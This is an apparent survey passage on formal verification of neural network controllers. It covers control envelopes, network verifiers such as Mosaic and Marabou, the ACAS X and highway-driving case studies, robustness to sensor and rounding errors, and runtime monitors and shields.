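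In the model, the concentration from one dose rises to a peak as the body absorbs the drug, then declines. The concentrations from several doses add up. The invariant is the safety property itself, that the concentration is at most C_safe.

For the car, the safety property d ≥ 0 failed as an invariant because the car's speed could still carry it into the obstacle. For the drug, the part of earlier doses that the body has not yet absorbed plays the same role as speed. Sirman and colleagues handle this by assuming that the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, so the contributions of all earlier doses are past their peaks whenever the network picks a new dose.

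The condition on the network follows quickly. Let c be the concentration at the moment of dosing. From then on, the earlier doses contribute less and less, and the new dose never contributes more than its peak. The total therefore stays within the limit if

`c + (peak of the new dose) ≤ C_safe`

This condition is linear, which is not obvious from the model, whose equations contain exponentials. The time to the peak depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, but not on the size of the dose. The peak is therefore a constant multiplied by the dose, and the exponentials appear only in the constant. With the example values that Daggitt and colleagues give for the same case study, the condition is roughly

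`c + 0.0415 · N ≤ 30`

If the concentration is 20, the network may give a dose of up to about 240 in the model's units. The exact constant may be an irrational number, which the verifier cannot represent. The verifier therefore uses a slightly larger fraction, and the theorem prover Rocq proves that the fraction is large enough.

The system proof refers only to the concentration. The verifier must check that the network meets the condition for every combination of the other four inputs within the permitted ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms. The proof still holds when the temperature changes during treatment, because the check covers all temperatures in the range.

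The theorem, as Sirman and colleagues state it, has a gap because its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the controller gave. If a patient already has some of the drug in the blood when treatment starts, the first dose accounts for it, but the formula omits it at all later times. This looks easy to fix, because the initial amount only declines and the same argument applies to it. The guarantee also covers only overdoses. The network was trained on synthetic data, and nobody has evaluated how well it treats an infection.

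### Joining the two proofs inside a theorem prover

In the work of Teuber and colleagues, KeYmaera X checks the envelope, a separate verifier checks the network, and a theorem proved on paper connects the two results. The theorem is correct, but Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, see a weakness in relying on a person to apply it correctly to a particular car. No machine checks that the verifier received the right formula, with the inputs in the right order and units, or that it checked the same network that will drive the car.

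Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs before training, which causes trouble because the system proof uses the original units. In a 2024 version of the crosswind car, positions between −4 and 4 metres become numbers between 0 and 1, so the proof refers to a reading of 3.25 metres while the network receives 0.90625. This is easy to handle with two inputs, but a network that processes images may have tens of thousands, and a human reader then can't interpret a condition on the rescaled numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect the proof's quantities to the network's inputs the *embedding gap*. Engineers commonly write the condition three times, for the training software, the network verifier and the theorem prover, and then judge informally that all three versions agree.

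Vehicle is a small programming language for writing the condition once, in metres or degrees. The program for the crosswind car consists of the network's input and output types, the rescaling, and the inequality. The compiler turns it into a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and code for a theorem prover.

The theorem prover treats the network as a function with unknown contents. It accepts one fact about that function, the condition that Marabou verified, and the rest of the safety proof builds on that fact. Each time the prover Agda checks the proof, it calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored verification result and compares the network file's fingerprint with that of the file Marabou checked. If someone has retrained the network since then, the fingerprints differ and the old result no longer counts. Daggitt and colleagues added support for three more provers,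 Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the crosswind theorem in all four. The fingerprint check works only in Agda and Rocq so far.

*Vancomycert* contains a mistake of the kind that this prevents. The correct way to round the exponentials depends on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it eliminates it. The paper's explanation swaps the signs for these two cases, but the Vehicle code has them right. Marabou's queries and the statement in Rocq both come from the code, so the error in the explanation did no harm. If the code had contained it too, the proof in Rocq would have failed.

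The theorem prover takes Marabou's result as an axiom (or, in Isabelle/HOL, as an explicit assumption) without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's compiler could invalidate the whole proof. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and want Vehicle to supply proofs that the prover can check. Some verifiers can already produce such proofs, and Imandra has a program for checking them, but Vehicle does not yet use either.

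Vehicle also cannot yet replace VerSAILLE for the braking car. The car's condition C contains squares, and Marabou accepts only linear conditions. Vehicle can express C, but according to Daggitt and colleagues, the verifiers that handle polynomials do not yet support the standard file format that Vehicle needs. An engineer who needs a polynomial condition therefore has to connect the network's proof to the control rule's proof on paper, because the machine-checked connection is available only for linear conditions.

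### When a safe network fails the check

ψ is sufficient for safety, but it may not be necessary. A network that fails the query has left the envelope in some state, and the envelope may forbid actions that are perfectly safe.

The envelope for the braking car can reject a network even when its braking is safe. Suppose the car is 0.6 metres from the obstacle, moving at 2 metres per second, and the network brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car stops after half a second with 10 centimetres to spare. But v + aT is 2 − 4 = −2, so C is false, and the envelope would reject the network for braking a little more gently than it could have.

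The remedy is a more permissive envelope. Here it takes one more option, for the case in which the car comes to rest before the cycle ends:

`v + aT < 0  and  v² ≤ −2ad`

In the example, 4 ≤ 4.8, so the action now passes. With this addition, C allows every action that leaves the car able to stop, because J is the weakest condition that works. If a network's output is within the car's limits but still violates C in some state in J, the objection no longer applies, because if the cycle lasts its full length, the car will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does afterwards.

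For more complicated plants, the most permissive envelope is hard to find by hand. *CESAR* automates the search. The engineer supplies a sketch of the envelope that lists the possible actions but leaves blank the conditions under which each is allowed, and the algorithm fills the blanks with conditions that are as permissive as possible. It first characterises the best envelope as the solution of a game, then derives explicit formulas from that characterisation. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) generalises the approach to hybrid games.

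Some learning methods train a second component, the critic, to predict how well an action will turn out. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, points out that if the critic rates an action highly during training but the envelope forbids it, either the critic is too optimistic or the envelope is too conservative, and that telling which is an open problem.

A network can also fail because of a state it would never reach. For example, a network that always keeps the car below 5 metres per second may output nonsense at 12, and the query will find it. A stricter envelope, rather than a more permissive one, helps in this case. The engineer can add v ≤ 5 to the invariant and forbid every action that would take the car above that speed. The query then covers fewer states and this network can pass, but the guarantee applies only if the car starts at 5 metres per second or less.

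Even with the best possible envelope, a network can easily fail the query on the edge of J, where v² = 2Bd. There the car avoids the obstacle only if it brakes at its full 5 metres per second squared. An output of −4.99 fails, and training seldom produces an exact value. The usual fix is to clip the output, so that anything below −5 counts as −5, and to train the network to aim lower than necessary near the edge.

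Sirman and colleagues had the same problem at the concentration limit, where the only safe dose is zero but their network always outputs a slightly positive number. They verify the ordinary condition up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they require the dose to be below a tiny threshold and treat any such dose as zero. The proof therefore applies only to a device that rounds these doses down to zero.

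## Checking the network against its one-step condition

A network verifier has to check whether any of infinitely many states satisfies "J and not C", so it cannot test them one at a time. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verifiers usually search for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

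### A network in linear pieces

Most verifiers are built for networks of *ReLU* neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. Once the sign of each sum is fixed, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is a linear formula of its inputs. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided regions, with one linear formula in each.

A tiny network from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, shows this. Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1:

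`output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)`

The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first neuron always passes it on unchanged and is called *stable*. The difference x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, so the second neuron is *unstable*. The network's output is 2x₁ if x₁ is at least x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, so it never exceeds 2.

Each piece is easy to check, but every unstable neuron can double the number of pieces. With 270 unstable neurons there could be 2²⁷⁰ pieces, an 82-digit number. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

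### Bounds first, then cases

Verifiers avoid checking most of the pieces individually by computing bounds. Suppose we want to prove that the tiny network's output never exceeds 2.2. The first neuron's output is at most 2 and the second's is at most 1, which gives a bound of 3, too high to prove this. The bound is loose because no input maximizes both neurons, since the first reaches its maximum only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = 0.

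*Bound propagation* does better by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It encloses every unstable neuron between two straight lines. For a sum z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. If the upper line replaces the second neuron, the output is at most

`(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5`

which is at most 2.5. That is closer, but still above 2.2. The verifier now splits the problem into the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. In each case the second neuron is stable, the formula is exact and the bound is 2, so the property holds.

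*Branch and bound* repeats these steps on larger networks. If the bounds prove the property for a case, that case is done. Otherwise the verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the case again, either by fixing the sign of a neuron's sum or by cutting the input region in two. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition among network verifiers, computes the bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor and tightens them by adjusting the slopes of the enclosing lines.

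*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes scoring that strongly discourages wrong answers. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result. If two tools disagreed, the organisers ran the claimed counterexample through the network, but there is no equally simple test for a claimed proof.

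The size of the input region often affects the difficulty of verification more than the size of the network does. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed a car controller with 500 neurons, starting from a very small set of positions and speeds. In their first pass, only 7 neurons were unstable, meaning that they could change sign within the region analysed. The query "J and not C" covers every state in J, from a parked car to one at full speed, so many more neurons can change sign. For the same reason, we can infer little about controllers from results on local robustness, which concern small changes to a single input. Teuber and colleagues note that local robustness verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons but cover only a tiny fraction of the input space.

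### Why physics makes the query harder

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so J contains v², and in C the network's output a is squared and multiplied by v. But standard verifiers, such as Marabou, accept only linear constraints. They also require a fixed format, with one set of input conditions and a list of unsafe output regions. The conditions in "J and not C" can be nested in any way. The queries for an aircraft system had up to 112 different inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep.

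One way around the problem is to replace the physics with a piecewise linear approximation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a drone stability benchmark that uses a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. A verifier for ReLU networks can then handle the controller and the plant together, but its result holds for the imitation, which may differ from the original equations.

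Teuber and colleagues keep the original equations. Their algorithm, Mosaic, breaks a polynomial query into linear ones, passes them to an existing verifier, and tests any counterexamples against the exact polynomials.

### How Mosaic works

Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. In the braking car with B = 5, J requires v² ≤ 10d. For speeds between 10 and 12, v² lies between 22v − 121 and 22v − 120, so every state in J with such a speed also satisfies

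`22v − 121 ≤ 10d`

A linear verifier can use this condition in place of J, but it then checks slightly more states than those that satisfy J. For example, at v = 12 and d = 14.35 the linear condition holds, but J is false because the car needs 14.4 metres to stop. Mosaic treats the squares in C similarly, adding the linear conditions to the query and keeping the exact ones for later.

Narrower speed ranges give tighter lines but more queries. In tests on cruise-control networks, Teuber and colleagues found that tighter approximation sometimes shortened the analysis and sometimes lengthened it. The runs with approximation took 47 to 300 seconds.

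Mosaic next splits the input space into tiles. Within a tile, each linear condition on the inputs is either true everywhere or false everywhere. Mosaic then combines all the unsafe output regions that belong to a tile into a single query. For each query, the underlying verifier, nnenum, computes the set of outputs that the network can produce on the tile, which takes a lot of computation. A simpler method with a separate query for each unsafe region would repeat that work every time. In an illustration by Teuber and colleagues, seven unsafe regions lie above three tiles, and Mosaic needs three queries.

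On one of the aircraft networks, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion. Most of those 39 trillion combinations are contradictory, for instance because they require a speed to be both below 3 and above 5, and only about 67,000 are arithmetically possible. Grouping the output regions by tile reduces the number of useful queries from about 67,000 to 19,000, a factor of about 3.5. The rest of the saving comes from discarding contradictory combinations before they multiply.

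### Testing counterexamples exactly

A counterexample to a linear query may be an artefact of the approximation, as the state at d = 14.35 is. To check, Mosaic takes the whole region around the counterexample where the network follows the same linear formula, and substitutes that formula into the exact constraints.

Suppose, in an invented example for the braking car, that the network computes a = −v/4 in such a region. With T = 1, the inequality in C becomes

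`0.5625v² ≤ 10d − 8.75v`

The inequality now contains only d and v, so a solver for polynomial arithmetic can decide whether the region contains a state where J holds and the inequality fails. One such state is d = 18 and v = 12, if the region includes it. J holds there because 144 ≤ 180, but the network brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so after one second the car is moving at 9 metres per second with 7.5 metres left, and it needs 8.1 metres to stop. If the region contained no such state, Mosaic would discard the region and continue the search.

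Teuber and colleagues prove that, for piecewise linear networks with bounded inputs and outputs, Mosaic reports "unsafe" exactly when a real counterexample exists. The proof ignores rounding in the network's arithmetic. The worst-case running time is exponential in the number of neurons and doubly exponential in the number of inputs. Controllers often have few inputs, so this is much better than giving the entire network to a polynomial solver, which could take time doubly exponential in the number of neurons. They tried this with six general-purpose solvers on two versions of a 256-neuron cruise-control network. None reached an answer, and three hit the 12-hour time limit. Mosaic took about a minute and a half on one version and two minutes on the other.

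Mosaic can also list every counterexample region. The original network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues used these regions to retrain it, starting about 13% of the training runs inside them. After two rounds, the network passed the check everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 units, where a simple emergency brake can take over.

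### Eight networks for avoiding collisions

The largest test of the method is on ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Other researchers had trained neural networks to issue its vertical advisories, aiming for safety with as few alerts as possible. The previous advisory determines which network is used. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons each and selects one of nine advisories.

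Teuber and colleagues checked eight of these networks against a control envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. The safety property rules out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Teuber and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, was in level flight. Their analysis covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second and times to a possible collision of 6 to 40 seconds.

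| Previous advisory | Result | Running time | Counterexample regions | First counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | after 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | after 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | after 58 min |
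| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | after 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | after 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | after 32 min |

Two networks passed and six failed. For the "do not climb" network, the linear approximation produced false counterexamples that only the exact test could rule out. The number of regions does not measure how much of the state space is unsafe, because each region covers one linear piece of the network and some pieces are tiny.

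For each of the six networks, Teuber and colleagues show a flight that ends in a near collision, so the networks didn't fail their checks because the envelope was too strict. In one flight, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network reverses this to a descent. The near collision follows 6 seconds later, although it was still avoidable when the instruction changed.

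The two positive results are narrower than the word "safe" suggests. One of the nine advisories is "clear of conflict", which asks nothing of the pilot, and Teuber and colleagues followed earlier work in ignoring it. A network that stays silent when it should warn the pilot can therefore still pass. The proofs also depend on the intruder's level flight. In a partial search without this assumption, both "safe" networks had counterexamples. After "do not climb", for instance, one of them told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which led to a near collision. (This search interpreted the advised speeds as relative to the other aircraft.)

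Each network's advice also determines which network makes the next decision. If a network that passed the check advises a climb, the next decision comes from the network for climbing, which failed. A guarantee over unbounded operation for the whole system would require every network that can take over to pass.

### An airship that never crashed in testing

In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the airship flew for 30,000 time steps without crashing. They expected the verifier to show that the network was safe, or nearly so.

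For obstacles with a circumference of 40, the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Training and the test flights had both drawn the turbulence at random from a uniform distribution. The airship is endangered only by particular sequences of gusts, which are extremely rare in random wind. A safety proof must hold for every possible sequence of gusts, including these.

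The analysis took 4.1 hours and confirmed 72 counterexample regions. The verifier allowed only 4 seconds for each exact test, so it left other regions marked as potentially unsafe. The counterexamples show that the network does not satisfy its condition, but they don't show how often such an airship would crash in real weather, which depends on how often the dangerous gusts occur.

### Following the whole loop for a few seconds

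Tools for bounded-time reachability don't need an invariant. They compute a set of reachable states for one control cycle at a time, starting each cycle from the set computed for the previous one.

The sets the tool computes are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess accumulates. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees in every step, the true set is a square, and the tool stores each set as an upright box. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. The tool then rotates this larger box and encloses the result in another upright box. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Boxes also don't record how quantities are related. If the fast cars are all far from the obstacle and the slow ones are near it, the box still contains a fast car near the obstacle,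 and the tool may report a collision that cannot happen.

Tools can reduce this error by analysing several steps together, but the problem then contains a copy of the network for each step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shortens the calculation by working from both ends. FABRIC computes forward from the initial states and backward from the unsafe ones, and the system is safe if the two sets do not overlap. A similar backward calculation from the goal shows that the system reaches it. For a car controller with 1,000 neurons, FABRIC proved both properties over 50 steps, or 10 seconds, in about 13 minutes, while forward analysis alone took 49 minutes. On an easy benchmark with a cart, the backward analysis took more time than it saved.

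CLIPPER, the tool from *Closing the Loop*, applies branch and bound to the network and the plant together. It can split a neuron or refine its approximation of the plant's physics. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 competition for neural control systems, after replacing continuous motion with discrete steps. The required property was true in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six, over periods of 3 to 20 seconds. It took half a second on the five-second cruise-control problem. No tool in the comparison solved the problems with a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. On all 12 problems, CLIPPER refined its approximation of the physics and never split a neuron, since most of the error came from the plant.

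A harder test involved a car that uses camera images to brake for an obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided its distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but a short argument about how much drag slows the car was enough for 1,105 of them, without any analysis of the network. Reachability analysis of the network therefore contributed only the other 11, although the experiments used 120 hours on a graphics processor.

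In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) argue that tools that propagate sets are often too conservative to certify a safe system. Their method calculates how close the system can come to failure from each state in the worst case, including errors in the system's estimate of its own position. This avoids much of the conservatism, but the guarantee still holds only up to a fixed time.

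A reachability tool could in principle prove unbounded safety by showing that no run leaves J within one cycle. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, which accepts only sets with flat sides. A set slightly larger than J includes states from which a crash is unavoidable, so the check always fails. A slightly smaller set omits states near the edge of J, where the network is most likely to make a mistake. With one choice of settings, the original cruise-control network passed this check even though it was known to cause crashes.

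The evaluation also included ordinary reachability analysis with NNV and three similar tools from 2022. Only NNV proved anything, taking 12 minutes to show that 0.009% of the states were safe for a tenth of a second. Mosaic took two minutes to cover all the states for unlimited time. The comparison favours Mosaic because a person had already found the invariant and proved the envelope safe, while the reachability tools had to analyse the physics themselves.

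### How large a network can be

In 2024, 270 neurons, the size of the collision-avoidance networks, was close to the limit for proving properties over a network's entire input space. Athavale and colleagues have since proved one such property, *global robustness*, for larger networks. A network is globally robust if it puts two inputs in the same class whenever they differ by no more than a small amount and it classifies them with high confidence. Proving this requires comparing two runs of the network for every pair of nearby inputs. Earlier work on this property had handled networks of up to 15 neurons.

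Their tool, TwoSafe, proved it over the full input range of a 500-neuron network that recognises what a person is doing from 561 sensor readings. One version of the proof took 2.5 seconds. TwoSafe also handled a 300-neuron network from another collision-avoidance system, but only on part of its input range. That took 3 minutes when the property applied only to classifications with at least 99% confidence, and nearly two hours when the threshold was 70%. The smaller network was harder partly because it has more layers, six in total, for approximation errors to pass through. The 500-neuron network had also been trained in a way that tends to make verification easier.

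The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The verified network for the crosswind car is far larger, with more than 20,000 nodes, but it has only two inputs and a linear condition. A verifier can cut a two-dimensional region into small pieces, and most neurons are stable on each piece. With 561 inputs, halving each range just once would produce 2⁵⁶¹ pieces.

None of these larger proofs involves polynomial constraints like those of the braking car, so they do not show that Mosaic could check a 500-neuron controller. Mosaic still benefits from progress on linear verifiers, since it passes most of its work to one. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that another obstacle to further case studies is that few available neural controllers are safe for unlimited time.

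## From the proved model to the running system

The proofs so far assume that the braking car measures its distance to the obstacle exactly, computes its network's output without rounding, achieves exactly the commanded acceleration, and moves exactly as the differential equations describe. No real car does all of this. An engineer can account for the errors in the proof if they are small and have known limits. If the plant model itself may be wrong, the car has to check its own behaviour while it drives.

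### A robot that creeps into the wall

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber and colleagues show with a small example how an error of any size can defeat a valid proof. A robot in a corridor is at distance p from a wall. At least once every T seconds it chooses its speed v toward the wall, and it cannot reverse. Safety means p ≥ 0. The envelope allows any speed that keeps the robot short of the wall for one cycle:

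`v ≥ 0  and  p − Tv ≥ 0`

The envelope is safe in exact arithmetic, with p ≥ 0 as the invariant. Suppose, though, that the actual speed can differ from the chosen one by up to δ. Even at v = 0, the most cautious choice, the robot may still creep forward at speed δ. If δ is 1 millimetre per second and the robot stands 1 centimetre from the wall, it can pass the wall after 10 seconds. Stopping farther away only delays this, because the robot can never regain the distance it loses.

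A larger safety margin therefore doesn't help, but letting the robot reverse (v < 0) does, because it can then always choose a velocity with p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. At the wall, where p = 0, it must back away at speed δ or faster.

### A game between controller and disturbance

Teuber and colleagues define a game to separate envelopes that tolerate errors from those that don't. In each pass, the disturbance may first alter the sensor reading within a fixed bound. The controller then picks an action that the envelope allows, the disturbance alters that action within another bound, and the plant moves. The envelope is *robust* if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system safe for any number of passes.

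An ordinary safety proof shows that every allowed action is safe. Robustness requires that each situation have at least one action that remains safe under every permitted error. If the errors are all zero, this means the controller must always have an allowed action, so a robust envelope cannot be vacuous in the way that the car without brakes was.

Solving such games is difficult in general, so Teuber and colleagues give a condition in plain arithmetic that implies robustness. With C(s, a) for "the controller condition allows action a in state s", it reads:

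```
for every state s in J and every reading r the sensor may give for s,
there is an action a such that
    C(r, a) is true, and
    C(s, a + error) is true for every permitted error
```

An algorithm can decide whether this holds. For the corridor robot with a reverse gear, an exact sensor and a top speed of Vmax in both directions, it holds if δ is at most Vmax/2. At the wall, the robot must choose a speed of −δ or less, so that an error of +δ does not push it forward. If it chooses −δ, an error of −δ produces a speed of −2δ, which is within the envelope only if 2δ is at most Vmax.

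The condition can fail for a robust envelope, because it covers all states in J, including any that never occur. If the condition holds, a safe action exists in each situation, but a real controller may be unable to identify it, because the action may depend on the true state s and the controller sees only the reading r.

The check on the network closes this gap. There the action is no longer open, since the network N computes it from the reading:

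`for all s in J, all readings r for s and all errors:  C(s, N(r) + error)`

A network verifier can treat the errors as additional inputs with limited ranges. If the envelope isn't robust to those errors, no network passes, so the envelope is worth testing first. Otherwise, an engineer may keep retraining a network when the envelope is at fault.

For the corridor robot, Teuber and colleagues use the formula v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10) instead of a network. With T = 1, they prove it safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the reading and the speed. If the sensor reads 0.25 at the wall instead of 0, the formula gives a speed of about −0.256. A speed error of +0.25 raises that to −0.006, so the robot is still just backing away. Replacing 9.5 with 10 keeps the formula safe in exact arithmetic, but the speed at the wall is then zero, which leaves no room for error.

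If the proof tolerates some error, the controller can run on cheaper hardware. The tool Daisy writes code in *fixed-point arithmetic*, which uses a fixed number of binary digits after the point. It also guarantees a limit on the total rounding error. A 32-bit version of the robot's formula took 68 machine cycles to run. With a permitted error of 0.25, Daisy needed at most 17 bits and the code took 30 cycles.

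### Cruise control and aircraft with rounding errors

The cruise-control envelope from the 2024 work failed the test because, at the edge of its invariant, even the slightest error can make full braking too weak. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved the new one safe and robust. They then verified the 256-neuron cruise-control network again, allowing an error of up to 1.0 in its acceleration.

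The verification also covered a new network that chooses among three accelerations, and the two aircraft networks that had passed the earlier check. The aircraft results still hold only under their earlier restrictions, such as the requirement that the intruder stay in level flight.

| Network | Verification without errors | Verification with bounded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min |
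| Cruise control, three accelerations | 59 s | 1 min |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min |

A network that chooses from a list of actions needs a different kind of argument. It scores each action and picks the highest-scoring one, so when two scores are nearly equal, even a tiny rounding error can change the choice. No amount of precision prevents this, so the proof has to show that both actions are safe wherever the choice could change.

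For each of the four networks, Daisy then took one and a half to two hours to produce code that stays within the verified error. The guarantee now covers the chip's arithmetic, provided Daisy's error bound is correct.

### A simulator that did not follow its specification

Bounding the errors does not help if the plant works differently from the model. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) encountered this problem in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, which takes up a public challenge. The organisers supplied a written specification of highway driving, a simulator called highway-env, and neural networks trained in it.

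Their proof follows the specification. Two cars drive in one lane. The front car may change its acceleration at any moment, within its limits. The car behind makes a decision at least every T seconds, at irregular intervals, and its brakes may deliver anything between a guaranteed rate B_min and a maximum B_max. If x stands for position, v for speed and L for the length of a car, the core of the invariant is

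`x_rear + v_rear²/(2·B_min) + L  <  x_front + v_front²/(2·B_max)`

The two sides compare where the cars would stop if both braked now, the rear car as weakly as possible and the front car as strongly as possible. For example, if B_min is 4 metres per second squared, B_max is 8 and both cars drive at 20 metres per second, the rear car needs 50 metres to stop and the front car needs 25. The rear car must therefore keep a distance of more than 25 metres plus a car's length. The main proof holds for all values of the constants, and KeYmaera X checked it in 15 seconds. A second proof covers a controlled car that drives in front and must avoid being hit from behind.

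The first mismatch concerned the actions. In the specification, "brake" slows the car down, but in the configuration used for the supplied networks, it lowers a target speed, and another controller adjusts the car's speed toward that target. If the car drives at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "braking" sets the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The proof does not cover such a car, so Prebet and colleagues changed the configuration and trained a new network.

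According to Prebet and colleagues' presentation of the work, this network drove 1,000 simulated trips without a crash. The verifier then took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions in which the network violates its condition. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the front car made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

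The simulated traffic explains much of this. Highway-env moves the other cars using a formula developed to study congestion, which rarely makes them brake hard. The simulator also seems to start trips from a small part of the possible states, and it always gives the car full braking power, although the specification guarantees only a minimum. When Prebet and colleagues tested the network with a front car that makes emergency stops and with brakes that deliver only the guaranteed minimum, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 trips.

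They trained a second, smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons. This time 80% of the trips started inside the invariant, and in every control cycle each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 trips behind a braking car. Verification, now with up to five cars, still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

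In 221 of the simulations, the car crashed even if it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. The error was in the simulator, which moves the cars in small time steps instead of solving the differential equations. In the simplest such scheme, the car keeps its old speed until the end of each step. A car braking from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared stops after 10 metres, but this scheme gives 10.5 metres with 10 steps per second and 10.05 with 100. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, these crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

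They treated the specification as correct and the simulator as faulty because the challenge supplied a specification. They concede that the model is sometimes at fault, and that many projects have no document that could show which is wrong.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

A network that fails verification can still drive safely under supervision. The car's computer can evaluate C in every cycle. If the network's action violates C, a *runtime monitor* replaces it with a fallback action that the envelope always allows, such as full braking. If the network ranks several actions, a *shield* interferes less by picking the highest-ranked one that satisfies C.

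With either device, every action that reaches the car satisfies C. The second proof obligation therefore holds whatever the network computes, and nobody has to verify the network. But the monitor's arithmetic has to be reliable. The VeriPhy toolchain generates monitors with provably correct machine arithmetic, although Prebet and colleagues tested a simpler Python version without that guarantee.

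One experiment compared the first highway network with and without supervision on 1,000 trips that started inside the invariant. The reward measures how well the car drives.

| Front car | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency stops | 5.44, crashes in 99.6% of trips | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

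In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, and the shield did not reduce it. The monitored car never coasted, while the shielded car coasted in 6.3% of its time steps.

Prebet and colleagues write that the two devices provably avoid these crashes. This is true of the differential equations, but the simulator doesn't follow them exactly and can produce a crash even under full braking from inside the invariant. The absence of crashes in the simulator was therefore observed in tests, not proved.

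Verification before deployment remains useful where no fallback exists. Braking is an obvious fallback for a car in a single lane, but other systems may have no action that is safe in every state of the invariant. Frequent interventions by the monitor can also make the ride uncomfortable. Mitsch proposes adding to the training reward the margin by which an action satisfies C, so that the network learns to avoid triggering the monitor.

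### Noticing that the plant has changed

Shields of this kind go back to Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). Their method, *Justified Speculative Control*, combines the check on actions with a *model monitor*, which compares the plant's latest movement with the movement predicted by the differential equations. If the braking car brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, one second later it should be moving at 5 metres per second and have covered 7.5 metres. If it is moving at 6 metres per second instead, the model is wrong, perhaps about the strength of the brakes.

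Fulton and Platzer prove that the method keeps the system safe during learning, with any learning algorithm, as long as the model is accurate. When the model monitor detects a discrepancy, the method lifts all restrictions and safety is no longer guaranteed. The learner may then try any action, because the restrictions came from a model that has turned out to be false, and returning to familiar conditions may require an action they ruled out.

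The guarantee also doesn't return automatically when the plant behaves normally again. For example, a patch of ice might carry the braking car out of J. Once the car is back on dry road, the model monitor passes again and full braking is still allowed, but the car is too close to stop. A supervised system therefore also has to check that it is still inside J. Because a model monitor can only check movements after they happen, its warning may come too late for a car that was near the edge of J.

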